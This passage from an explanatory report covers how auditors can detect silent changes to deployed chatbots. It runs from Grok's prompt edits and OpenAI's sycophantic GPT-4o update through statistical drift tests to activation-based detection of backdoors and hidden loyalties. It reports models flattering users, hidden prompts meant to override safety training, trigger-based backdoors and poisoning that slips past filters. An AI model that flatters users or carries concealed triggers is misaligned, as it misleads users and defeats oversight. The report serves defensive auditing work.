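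The fourth change was to the instructions. On 11 July, xAI told Grok not to blindly trust the mainstream media, and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper later measured the effects of the published prompts. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, once with each of several old prompts. The prompt of 11 July moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, but its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

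This is good evidence that the prompts mattered, because the reporters could change the prompt while keeping the rest of the system much the same. But the method can't reveal changes to old weights or filters, or instructions that xAI did not publish. The result on abortion suggests that a line in a prompt may not override what a model learned in training.

In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, including by claiming that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that the posts seemed to be disappearing from X. If Musk's explanation is right, users had provoked the answers with leading questions, and a record of prompt changes would contain no change that explains them. Under the plan announced in October 2026 to route some work to Claude and other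 models, Grok's published prompts would describe only part of the system that produces an answer.

Grok's replies are also public, so thousands of people can compare them. In a private conversation with a church's or party's model, a user who gets an odd answer can't tell whether anyone else has received it.

### Updates without a political purpose

OpenAI changed the personality of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that each looked useful, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

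By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from usage data and feedback that its new model was flattering users too much. That night it added instructions to the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, a process that took about 24 hours. A user who asked ChatGPT for advice before the weekend, on Monday morning and on Wednesday could have received answers from three different configurations under the same name.

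OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It conceded that its release notes contained too little information and promised to announce even subtle changes in future. The result was unintended and worse than OpenAI's tests had predicted. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured flattery.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for a succession of models. Programs have been able to request a model by that name since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases under it over nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded the releases in its public release notes, so they were not silent updates by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, but someone using an app built on the model would have no reason to read those notes.

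If the church's app requests another company's model by a general name, the app's answers can change even if no one at the church changes anything. Requesting an exact version gives some protection until the provider retires that version.

### Whether people notice a slant

According to OpenAI's account, the company gave the flattering model to a small group of ordinary users before the launch, and their ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Users rarely suspect an answer they like, and a doctrinal model that shifts towards what believers already want to hear might well receive better ratings.

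In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, some had one that suggested text against it, and some had no assistant. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue the assistant's side, and a survey immediately afterwards found that their own opinions had also moved towards it. Most did not notice the slant. The experiment did not measure how long the effect lasts.

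In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Hidden instructions set the chatbot's political leaning, as a system prompt would in a deployed product. Participants discussed unfamiliar policies with the chatbot and then divided a city's spare funds among services such as education and public safety. On average, those with a biased chatbot moved towards its position, even when it opposed their own party's. People who reported knowing more about AI moved somewhat less.

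These participants had no earlier version to compare with, so the studies measure whether people detect a slant, not a change. Users of a doctrinal model could do better if they know the doctrine well, or worse if they trust the model as an authority. No experiment seems to have tested how many users notice when a deployer alters a religious or political assistant they already know.

### What nine providers disclose

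Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard uses 29 questions to measure what companies tell outsiders about matters such as version names, records of changes and links between safety tests and models. They scored nine providers using only public documents and ordinary API access. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere had 22 points but a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

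| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or numbered version names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a version name that always refers to the same model | 5 of 9 |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 of 9 |
| Lists which version each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version used in its safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
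| Discloses the exact version behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders match the served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The last row matters most for anyone checking whether a tested model is the one in use. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 describes two systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers can request a version dated 7 August 2025, but the report does not state whether that version produced the published results. Anthropic came closest to making this clear, since its report on Claude Opus 4.7 covers the final released version. But some of the results in it are the highest scores from several internal versions, and outsiders must rely on Anthropic's statement that the model offered under that name is the one it tested.

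Eight of the nine providers publish release notes, but the notes cover new models and prices more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaves.

The same model can also differ between hosts. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it for another 143 days. The researchers scored seven hosts on four further criteria, and six hosts met three of them. One host, Replicate, labels each deployed model with a code computed from its contents. This kind of disclosure is therefore technically possible, though whether such codes can prove what a service is running is a separate problem.

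Contracts can also make outside checks harder. Cohere's terms prohibit most benchmarking, and five other providers forbid competing uses in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking. An outsider who tests a model every week to detect changes could therefore be breaking the provider's terms of service.

Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score does not mean a company conceals changes, because the company may keep careful internal records. One researcher did the scoring and the other checked the evidence, so it is unclear how closely two independent scorers would agree. The zeros are more reliable than the averages because the researchers searched for counterexamples before recording a zero.

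### What the law requires in late 2026

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date documentation, mainly for regulators and companies that build on the models, not for users. Abraham and Bucknall find that these rules centre on the model and leave terms such as "material" change largely undefined. The rules do not generally require a deployer to announce a new system prompt, document store or routing rule. The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, but a chatbot that complies can still have a secret instruction.

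Even fine-tuning usually takes too little computing power to give a deployer the legal duties of a developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on those duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. If the church trains its model three times over on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, it uses 15 million tokens, while developers train base models on trillions. The church could therefore train the model to reverse its teaching on fasting and remain far below the limit.

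The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to tell users about changes to a chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, which might cover a company that promises to publish every prompt and then hides one. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. It does not require them to publish prompts or document stores, and a church's or political party's own model would normally be far too small for the law to apply.

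The most relevant American rule applies only to government purchases. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models whose developers have not deliberately built in partisan judgments, unless users can readily see those judgments. A supplier can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents. This provision implies that a prompt can carry an ideology, but the order gives private users no right to see one.

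Chinese law relies on disclosure to the state. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, providers of publicly available services that can influence opinion must undergo a security assessment, register their algorithms, and update the registered details within ten working days of a change. Providers must also give users a general explanation of how a recommendation algorithm works. These duties do not require them to publish system prompts or announce each change to a document store. The measures exclude systems not offered to the public, so they would not have applied to the Xi Jinping Thought model while it was for internal use.

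Abraham and Bucknall propose that deployers log every change to prompts, filters, retrieval and routing, and disclose it within a fixed period. They would require documentation when answers to a large set of test questions shift beyond a threshold, and a full new evaluation when a model's capabilities or refusals change substantially. They also suggest rotating the questions or keeping some private, because companies could tune a system to behave steadily on known questions while letting it change elsewhere. For a doctrinal model, the log would need to include the approved texts and their order of precedence, because a church can reverse an answer by changing either.

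## Detecting a change by comparing answers over time

An auditor who cannot see a deployer's records can still compare the system's answers from different dates. The auditor asks each of a set of questions several times and stores the dated answers as a baseline. Later, the auditor asks the same questions in the same way and tests whether the two batches differ by more than the model's random variation.

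That last step needs statistics because small samples are misleading. Suppose the imagined church's model answers "sunset" 18 times out of 20 in January and 15 times out of 20 in June. Even if the model had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 40% of the time.

The baseline must also predate the change. If an official added the exemption for travellers before anyone stored a baseline, both batches will contain it and the comparison will not reveal it. The auditor should collect both batches in the same language and through the same route, since an app and an API can give different answers. Someone other than the deployer should keep the baseline.

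### The permutation test

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe a way to make this comparison using only the text of the answers. They adapted a test that Levin and others had designed for a different purpose, finding out whether a service was using someone else's system prompt. The auditor starts with the same number of old and new answers to each question, then follows five steps:

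1. An embedding model turns every answer into a vector, as retrieval software does with passages.
2. A program averages the vectors of all the old answers, and separately those of all the new ones.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between the two averages, s.
4. For each question, it pools the old and new answers, shuffles them and deals them into two groups of the original size. It then recomputes the two averages and their similarity.
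5. It repeats the shuffle many times and calculates

p = (number of shuffles with similarity ≤ s) / (number of shuffles)

If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like any shuffled one. The auditor reports a change if p is below 0.05, which means that fewer than 5% of shuffles separated the answers as much as the real dates did. The auditor shuffles the labels within each question because answers about fasting differ from answers about prayer whatever their date.

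Suppose the church's model answers one question four times before a suspected change and four times after it. Each "sunset" answer has the vector (1, 0) and each "nightfall" answer has (0, 1). If all four old answers are "sunset" and all four new ones are "nightfall", the averages have a similarity of 0. There are 70 ways to assign four of the eight answers to the old group and four to the new, and only two of them give a similarity that low, so p = 2/70, or about 0.03. If one of the new answers is still "sunset", the similarity is 0.32. Ten of the 70 assignments give a similarity that low, so p is 0.14 and the auditor cannot report a change. Real tests use longer vectors and more answers, and they sample the assignments at random because there are too many to list.

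### What the test caught

Kröger and Barkett simulated alterations by changing system prompts. In the religious experiment, they took a neutral prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" and added a sentence giving the model one of 20 outlooks, including Catholic, Muslim, atheist and Scientologist. In the political one, they told the model to sympathise with a controversy or conspiracy theory, usually without stating its view openly. They also rewrote the long prompt xAI published for Grok 4 to favour a conservative Christian outlook.

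For each experiment, GPT-4o wrote five general questions, such as whether religious traditions should influence national laws. The political questions never mentioned the conspiracy theories. For comparison, some pairs of batches came from identical prompts.

| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
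| Religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Political conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Political conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Political conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Rewritten Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The five false alarms in 196 unchanged pairs are a rate of 2.6%, within the 5% that the threshold allows. The 37 Grok detections are narrower evidence than they appear, because they all concern one rewritten prompt. That prompt mentioned traditional or biblical values in several places, and a single added line about travellers would be a much smaller change.

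Kröger and Barkett simulated all the alterations by changing a system prompt, and did not test fine-tuning or a changed document store. They wanted to use the prompt behind Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025, but xAI never published it. The test can also be too sensitive, detecting changes that have nothing to do with doctrine. Levin and others had found that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference.

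### How many answers an auditor needs

The number of answers depends on how small a change the auditor wants to detect. If readers have marked each answer as doctrinally correct or incorrect, the number needed in each batch is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after the change. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 answers in each batch. Detecting a fall to 85% requires about 140, while detecting a fall to 94% requires about 8,100.

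These answers have to be independent. Ten answers to each of 43 questions are enough to test whether the model has changed on those questions, but too few to show that its command of the doctrine in general has got worse, because ten answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how alike the answers to a question are. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the auditor needs 3.7 times as many answers, or about 1,600, spread over 160 questions.

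### A change confined to one topic

Suppose the church's doctrine covers 50 topics, and the auditor collects ten answers on each, or 500 per batch. The model is right 95% of the time on every topic until an official reverses its answer on travellers, and from then on it is always wrong about them. Its overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 93.1%. A test comparing the overall accuracy of two batches would detect that fall about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,400 answers per batch.

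The results for travellers alone are strong evidence of a change. If nine of ten answers were right before and none are right now, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 8,400 comparisons. Averaging vectors over many topics dilutes changes in the permutation test in the same way, so an auditor should run the test on each topic separately. Even then, it could miss a change that affects only rare wordings or particular users, which would take other methods to find.

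Testing each topic separately can produce many false alarms. When nothing has changed, fifty tests at the 5% level produce 2.5 false alarms on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. Repeating those tests weekly for a year would produce about 130. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that repeated monitoring raises this problem but do not solve it.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 topics, each p must fall below 0.001 instead of 0.05, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round at or below 5%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first p that isn't below its threshold.

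A complete reversal on travellers would still meet the stricter threshold, but smaller changes take many more answers to detect. To detect a fall from 95% to 60% on any one topic with 80% power, the auditor needs about 40 answers per topic, or 2,000 in each batch. A fall from 95% to 90% on one topic takes about 940 answers per topic, or 47,000 in each batch. If the same fall affects every topic, 430 answers in each batch are enough.

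Confirming an alarm often takes less work than demanding overwhelming evidence the first time. The auditor can test each topic at the 5% level, then collect new answers on the flagged topics and test them again. If the two tests are independent, only 0.25% of unchanged topics will be flagged both times, or about one false alarm in every eight rounds of 50 topics. The tests are independent only if the auditor sets aside part of the baseline for the second test, because reusing an unrepresentative baseline could cause the same false alarm twice.

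### Are two systems the same model?

Other tests compare a service with a trusted copy of the model its operator claims to run. Researchers designed them mainly to catch companies that sell access to an expensive model but secretly answer with a cheaper one. A church could use these tests on a doctrinal model by giving the approved weights to an independent auditor, who could then check the public service against that copy.

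Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed, collects several answers to each question from both systems. It compares how similar the answers are within each batch and between batches:

difference = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Each similarity is an average over pairs of answers. If pairs from the same system score 0.6 for both systems, and pairs from different systems score 0.5, the difference is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. For identical systems it should be near zero. The test then shuffles the labels that show which system gave each answer, to estimate how often chance would produce a difference at least this large.

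The usual version of the test counts characters that match in the same position, so trivial formatting differences can distort the result. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that it flagged a copy of Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service every time. The service had dropped the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the copy 21% of the time.

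Their own test, the rank-based uniformity test, needs one answer per question from the service, but it also needs the model's weights. A local copy of the model writes 100 answers to the same question. The auditor then scores all 101 by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens each chosen token stood, averaging the logarithms of these ranks. The service's answer gets a position r among the local ones:

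r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but if it runs a different one, the values of r bunch together, often near one end. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the values from 100 questions depart from an even spread.

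Zhu and colleagues tested both methods on hidden system prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They raised the share of answers produced under the hidden prompt from 0% to 100% and averaged each method's power, its probability of detecting the change, over that range. Average power was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the rank test and between 0.75 and 0.82 for Model Equality Testing. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass over the data. Neither method reliably detected compression to eight bits per weight.

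Some services report the probability of each token as well as the text, which lets an auditor detect a change with far fewer requests. Chauvin and others have proposed tracking these probabilities over time. An auditor repeats a short question, averages the log probability of a chosen token, and compares that average with the baseline. If an update lowers the probability of "sunset" from 90% to 88%, detecting the change by counting sampled answers would take about 3,800 answers in each batch, whereas the reported probability could reveal it after a few requests. The reported values can vary a little between requests, so the auditor has to measure that variation first and set the false-alarm rate accordingly. The method cannot be used with services that return only text.

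### Partial substitution and API-TAIL

A service may replace the model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for this case at the company TokenRhythm Technologies. It needs the claimed model's weights and 200 answers from the service, each to a different question. For each answer, the auditor uses the weights to calculate

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise

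The total surprise is the answer's negative log-likelihood under the claimed model, as in the tests of TypewriterLM's cutoff. The expected value is the average total surprise of the claimed model's own choices at the same points in the text. If an answer has a total of 32, an expected value of 20 and a standard deviation of 3, then z = (32 − 20) / 3 = 4, which would be very unusual for the claimed model.

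Honest services also differ in their temperature and other settings, which can make all their answers slightly more or less surprising. To correct for this, the auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one that brings the sum of the batch's z values closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that all the answers share, while individual answers from another model still stand out. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3.

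To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated honest answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations that varied in temperature, numerical precision, default prompt and repetition penalty. They chose the number of unusual answers that honest batches exceeded no more than 5% of the time under any configuration. In one setting, the test flags a service when more than seven of the 200 answers are unusual.

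Mei and colleagues then tested 26 honest services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. When they replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the test detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It was weakest when the replacement answers came from the previous release of the same Qwen model. With short answers, it detected the change 33% or 42% of the time, depending on who served that release, and with long answers from the developer's own platform, it never did. Changes to a model's doctrine may be closer to this case, because a model and a slightly retrained copy of it will agree on most of their text.

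Under the same calibration, Model Equality Testing and the rank test had no power to detect 10% substitution in the two short-answer settings where Mei and colleagues compared them. This shows how much power a test can lose when it is calibrated to tolerate honest variation, although the company was comparing its own method with its own adaptations of the other two.

System prompts strongly affected the results. One service states that it adds its own prompt, and API-TAIL flagged that service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An auditor of the church's model would therefore have to run the local copy with the church's approved prompt. A later alarm could then reveal a change in either the prompt or the model, but the auditor could not tell which from the alarm alone.

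### Fingerprints from obscure facts

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model without access to its weights by asking about facts at the edge of its knowledge. Most models know common facts and guess inconsistently about very obscure ones. For some questions in between, a model repeatedly gives the same answer, often a wrong one that other models do not share. On these questions, four reference models matched their own stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

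The auditor generates numerical questions through the developer's official service and keeps those that get the same answer under different prompts and settings. The auditor then asks them again to measure how often the model's answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6, the answers to 4.3% of 681 questions changed. To allow for sampling error, the method takes an upper confidence limit on that rate, here a little over 6%, and tests whether a suspect service's answers differ more often than that. With this many questions, a service would fail at a rate of about 8% or more. Two resellers of the model had rates of 19.7% and 47.9%.

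Fang and colleagues' method detected all 155 substitutions in the main experiment without a false alarm. They also varied the role prompts, temperatures and retrieved text, as honest companies do. In 30 trials under those conditions, their method raised no false alarms and Model Equality Testing raised 29.

That tolerance is a drawback when checking a doctrine. If a customer-service prompt and a medical prompt leave the fingerprint unchanged, a new prompt line exempting travellers from the fast probably would too. But an auditor can use the fingerprint alongside the permutation test. If the answers on fasting have changed and the fingerprint has not, the cause is more likely to be a change to the prompt or document store, or light retraining, than a new base model. Fang and colleagues did not test doctrinal changes, so this pattern only suggests where to look first.

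The tests differ in what they require and how well they work, and the published figures come from different experiments:

| Test | What the auditor needs | False alarms | Power | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test (Kröger and Barkett) | Stored answers | 5 of 196 | 444 of 454 prompt changes | Repeated answers to five questions |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted copy | 8% to 14% when only the graphics card differed | 0.21 to 0.63 on average for four-bit copies | 100 requests |
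| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | 6% to 9% when only the graphics card differed | 0.39 to 0.64 on average for four-bit copies | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | Weights | Up to 6.9% on ordinary honest services | Median of 99% for 10% substitution | Under $0.16 and two to eight minutes on a graphics card |
| Obscure facts (Fang and colleagues) | Access to the official service | 0 of 16 | 155 of 155 full substitutions | Up to $0.67, after setting up the questions |

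### Harmless changes that trigger alarms

Companies constantly adjust the software and hardware behind a model, and a sensitive test may detect adjustments that have no effect on doctrine. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) measured how often such adjustments happen, using a code that OpenAI has attached to some API responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Over two months, the researchers sent the same request, with every setting fixed, 11,600 times to each of six model names and recorded the code each time.

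They found between 37 and 223 different codes for each name. Even a version dated May 2024, which developers would expect to stay fixed, had 37, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of responses. OpenAI is phasing out the codes and has not explained exactly what they represent, so a new code doesn't show that any answer changed. But the result shows that a fixed name doesn't guarantee a fixed configuration. A baseline collected in one hour may capture only a few of the configurations in use, so a later batch could differ from it even if nobody has altered the model.

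The remedy is to measure ordinary variation over time as well as within one batch. Facchini (2026) did this in *Auditing a Moving Target*, a study of bias in investment decisions. Language models decided how much to invest after reading a startup pitch in which the founder's name and university varied. Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests to one dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025, in September 2026 and five weeks after that.

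In the first round, the model gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money than other founders. A year later the gap was 0.37, and after five more weeks it was 0.38. The gap therefore changed about ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks, which suggests more than ordinary variation. The preference for female founders changed as much in the five weeks as it had in the year, so Facchini could not distinguish that change from noise.

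A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change over the year (p = 0.005). The evidence for any single effect was weaker. When Facchini treated every answer as independent, the fall in the elite-university gap was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.029). It was not significant when the analysis treated the 36 founder names as the independent units (p = 0.585). An auditor who counts repeated answers to a few doctrinal questions as independent evidence could likewise overstate the evidence for a change.

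Some models' answers shifted even within a single run. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite-university gap rose from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. The church's auditor should therefore collect the baseline in several sessions over some weeks and compare those sessions with one another. If the permutation test detects changes between sessions when the deployer's log shows none, the auditor should lower the threshold for p until such detections are rare. A lower threshold makes the test less sensitive and may also hide a small alteration made during those weeks.

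### Whether the answers moved away from the doctrine

None of these tests measures whether answers are faithful. A new base model could set off alarms on all 50 topics while every answer stays faithful. The tests could also miss an unfaithful change, because an embedding model may give nearly the same vector to "travellers may fast", which is faithful, and "travellers must fast", which is not.

To find out whether answers have moved away from the doctrine, people who know the texts have to score them. The auditor should mix the old and new answers and remove the dates, so that readers who suspect a change can't score the new ones more harshly. At least two readers should score each answer, and the auditor should report how often they agree. If the doctrine itself changed between the batches, the readers also need to know which texts were in force when the model gave each answer, which makes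 the dates harder to hide.

At two minutes per answer, each reader would need about 29 hours to score two batches of 430. Readers' mistakes also raise the number of answers needed. If they misjudge 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, a true fall from 95% to 90% looks like a fall from 90.5% to 86%, and detecting it takes about 800 answers per batch instead of 430. A language model could score the answers more cheaply, but the auditor would have to use the same version for both batches, because a change in the scoring model could look like a change in the doctrine.

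An auditor can save money by running the automatic tests often and paying readers to check only the topics the tests flag, plus a small random sample of the rest. The random sample is necessary because the tests could miss small differences, such as that between "may" and "must". A provider might also treat an auditor's queries differently from ordinary ones, so Ristea and Mavroudis, like Abraham and Bucknall, would keep some questions private and rotate them.

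The readers' scores also go out of date. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a claim about a system is useful later only if people can tell which configuration it describes. Of the four models Facchini audited in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name through the same service a year later. In their documents, the companies promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. New York City nevertheless lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

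Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, not only at fixed intervals. The church should run a new round of scoring after any update to the base model, prompt, document store or approved texts, and after any unexplained alarm. An auditor who relies on alarms has to test often enough to catch short-lived changes. A monthly test would probably have missed the 16 hours in which Grok praised Hitler, while a daily test might have caught them in a single batch.

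## Finding behaviour that appears only under some conditions

A daily test can detect a change only if the change affects the model's answers to the questions in the test. Suppose an official makes the imagined church's model tell travellers that they are exempt from the Friday fast, but only if they mention a business trip. If the auditor's questions about travellers mention only pilgrimages and family visits, the old and new answers will match, so neither a permutation test nor a careful reader will detect the change.

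Conditional behaviour appears only for certain inputs, topics or users. A backdoor is conditional behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a model. A trigger, such as a phrase, a subject, a date or a detail about the user, sets it off.

Repeating the same questions does not help if none of them meets the condition that triggers the behaviour. New questions drawn at random from real conversations give the auditor a better chance. If the behaviour appears only when a conversation mentions a business trip, and one in 1,000 does, a sample of 500 conversations has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. But if the behaviour appears only in the week before a church elects its leaders, a sample from any other week will miss it. An arbitrary trigger phrase is even harder to guess, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases.

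In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) point out that a hidden slant may appear only with certain wordings or for certain kinds of user, and even then only in some answers.

### From general bias to hidden loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from secret tampering, describe three ways to make a model serve an attacker, from the simplest to the most sophisticated:

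1. A model with a systematic ideological bias favours one side across political subjects, whoever is asking.
2. A model with a basic backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears.
3. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty works towards one actor's goals in many different situations, without needing a trigger, and adapts to avoid detection.

They think current models lack the ability to do the third. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses a broader definition that covers any model that secretly serves a particular actor. The church's model would meet this definition if it quietly took one bishop's side in every dispute, even without scheming.

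Banerjee and Aarne consider general bias the least worrying of the three because it shows up consistently, so an evaluator can detect it fairly easily by asking repeatedly about sensitive subjects. They expect disputes over what counts as neutral to cause more trouble. An evaluator of a doctrinal model can avoid these disputes by comparing the model's answers with the approved texts.

Their view holds up fairly well for gradual bias. Suppose the share of correct answers falls by one percentage point a month, from 95% to 83% over a year. An auditor who compares each month only with the previous one needs about 8,100 answers per batch to detect the first month's fall, but one who kept the original baseline needs only about 100 to detect the whole year's fall.

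Banerjee and Aarne's claim holds up less well for bias limited to one topic. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. An automated investigator that could chat freely with one version identified the slant in only 1 of 16 attempts. Banerjee and Aarne restrict their claim to broad bias, but someone who wants to change a church's teaching is more likely to target one ruling than all of them.

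### Inspecting the training examples

An auditor who has the training data can look for the examples that taught the behaviour. This is practical for the fine-tuning data of a small doctrinal model. Reading 10,000 question-and-answer pairs at one minute each would take about 170 hours, and a simple search would find every pair that mentions travel.

The base model's training text is far too large for this, and the church usually won't have access to it. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They calculate that if malicious text made up 0.00029% of a very large corpus, even a filter that removed 99.9% of that text would let enough through to plant a backdoor.

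Some harmful examples also look innocent. In subliminal learning, a model can pick up a preference from faithful paraphrases of ordinary prose. Banerjee and Aarne describe another experiment, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. In a third, the model learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, although neither appeared in the training data. Reading the examples can therefore expose careless changes, but finding nothing wrong doesn't rule out a carefully hidden one.

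### Comparing a model's internal activity

An auditor who has the weights can look inside the model while it reads. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector for every token, called an activation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At the middle layer, they calculated for each of the first five tokens

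difference = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before fine-tuning)

The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences still revealed what the fine-tuning was about. The researchers translated each difference into the tokens it most resembled, and added a scaled copy of it to the model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary". Another model had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. With the scaled difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

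An agent built on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Given these results and five prompts to try on both versions, it identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It worked out most of the specific details for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them.

These traces come from narrow training; the kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the narrow training data, the agents' average grade never exceeded the grade for naming the broad subject. Slocum and colleagues used the same mix to implant false claims that held up well under argument, so a firmly held belief may not leave a readable trace.

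Comparing a doctrinal model with its base model would also mostly reveal the doctrine, which the auditor already knows about. To find a hidden addition, the auditor should compare the suspect model with the version the church approved.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, designed a comparison specifically for conditional behaviour. The auditor starts with a clean reference model and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how far their activations still differ:

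score = sum over all layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model learns to copy the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. Prompts that set off the hidden behaviour should therefore get high scores.

One test model favoured redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that nearly met them scored 3.7 above. An auditor can get a useful lead without guessing the exact trigger. If the church's model had its exemption for business trips, other questions about work or travel might score high enough for the auditor to notice.

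The method gave weaker results on possible political censorship in two Chinese models. Prompts on subjects sensitive in China scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones for Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 for DeepSeek, below the cutoff of 1.6 for the top 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers they were looking for, which probably made the task easier. They acknowledge that a difference between two models doesn't show that anybody intended it, and that an arbitrary password has no related prompts that would help reveal it.

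### Searching for the trigger

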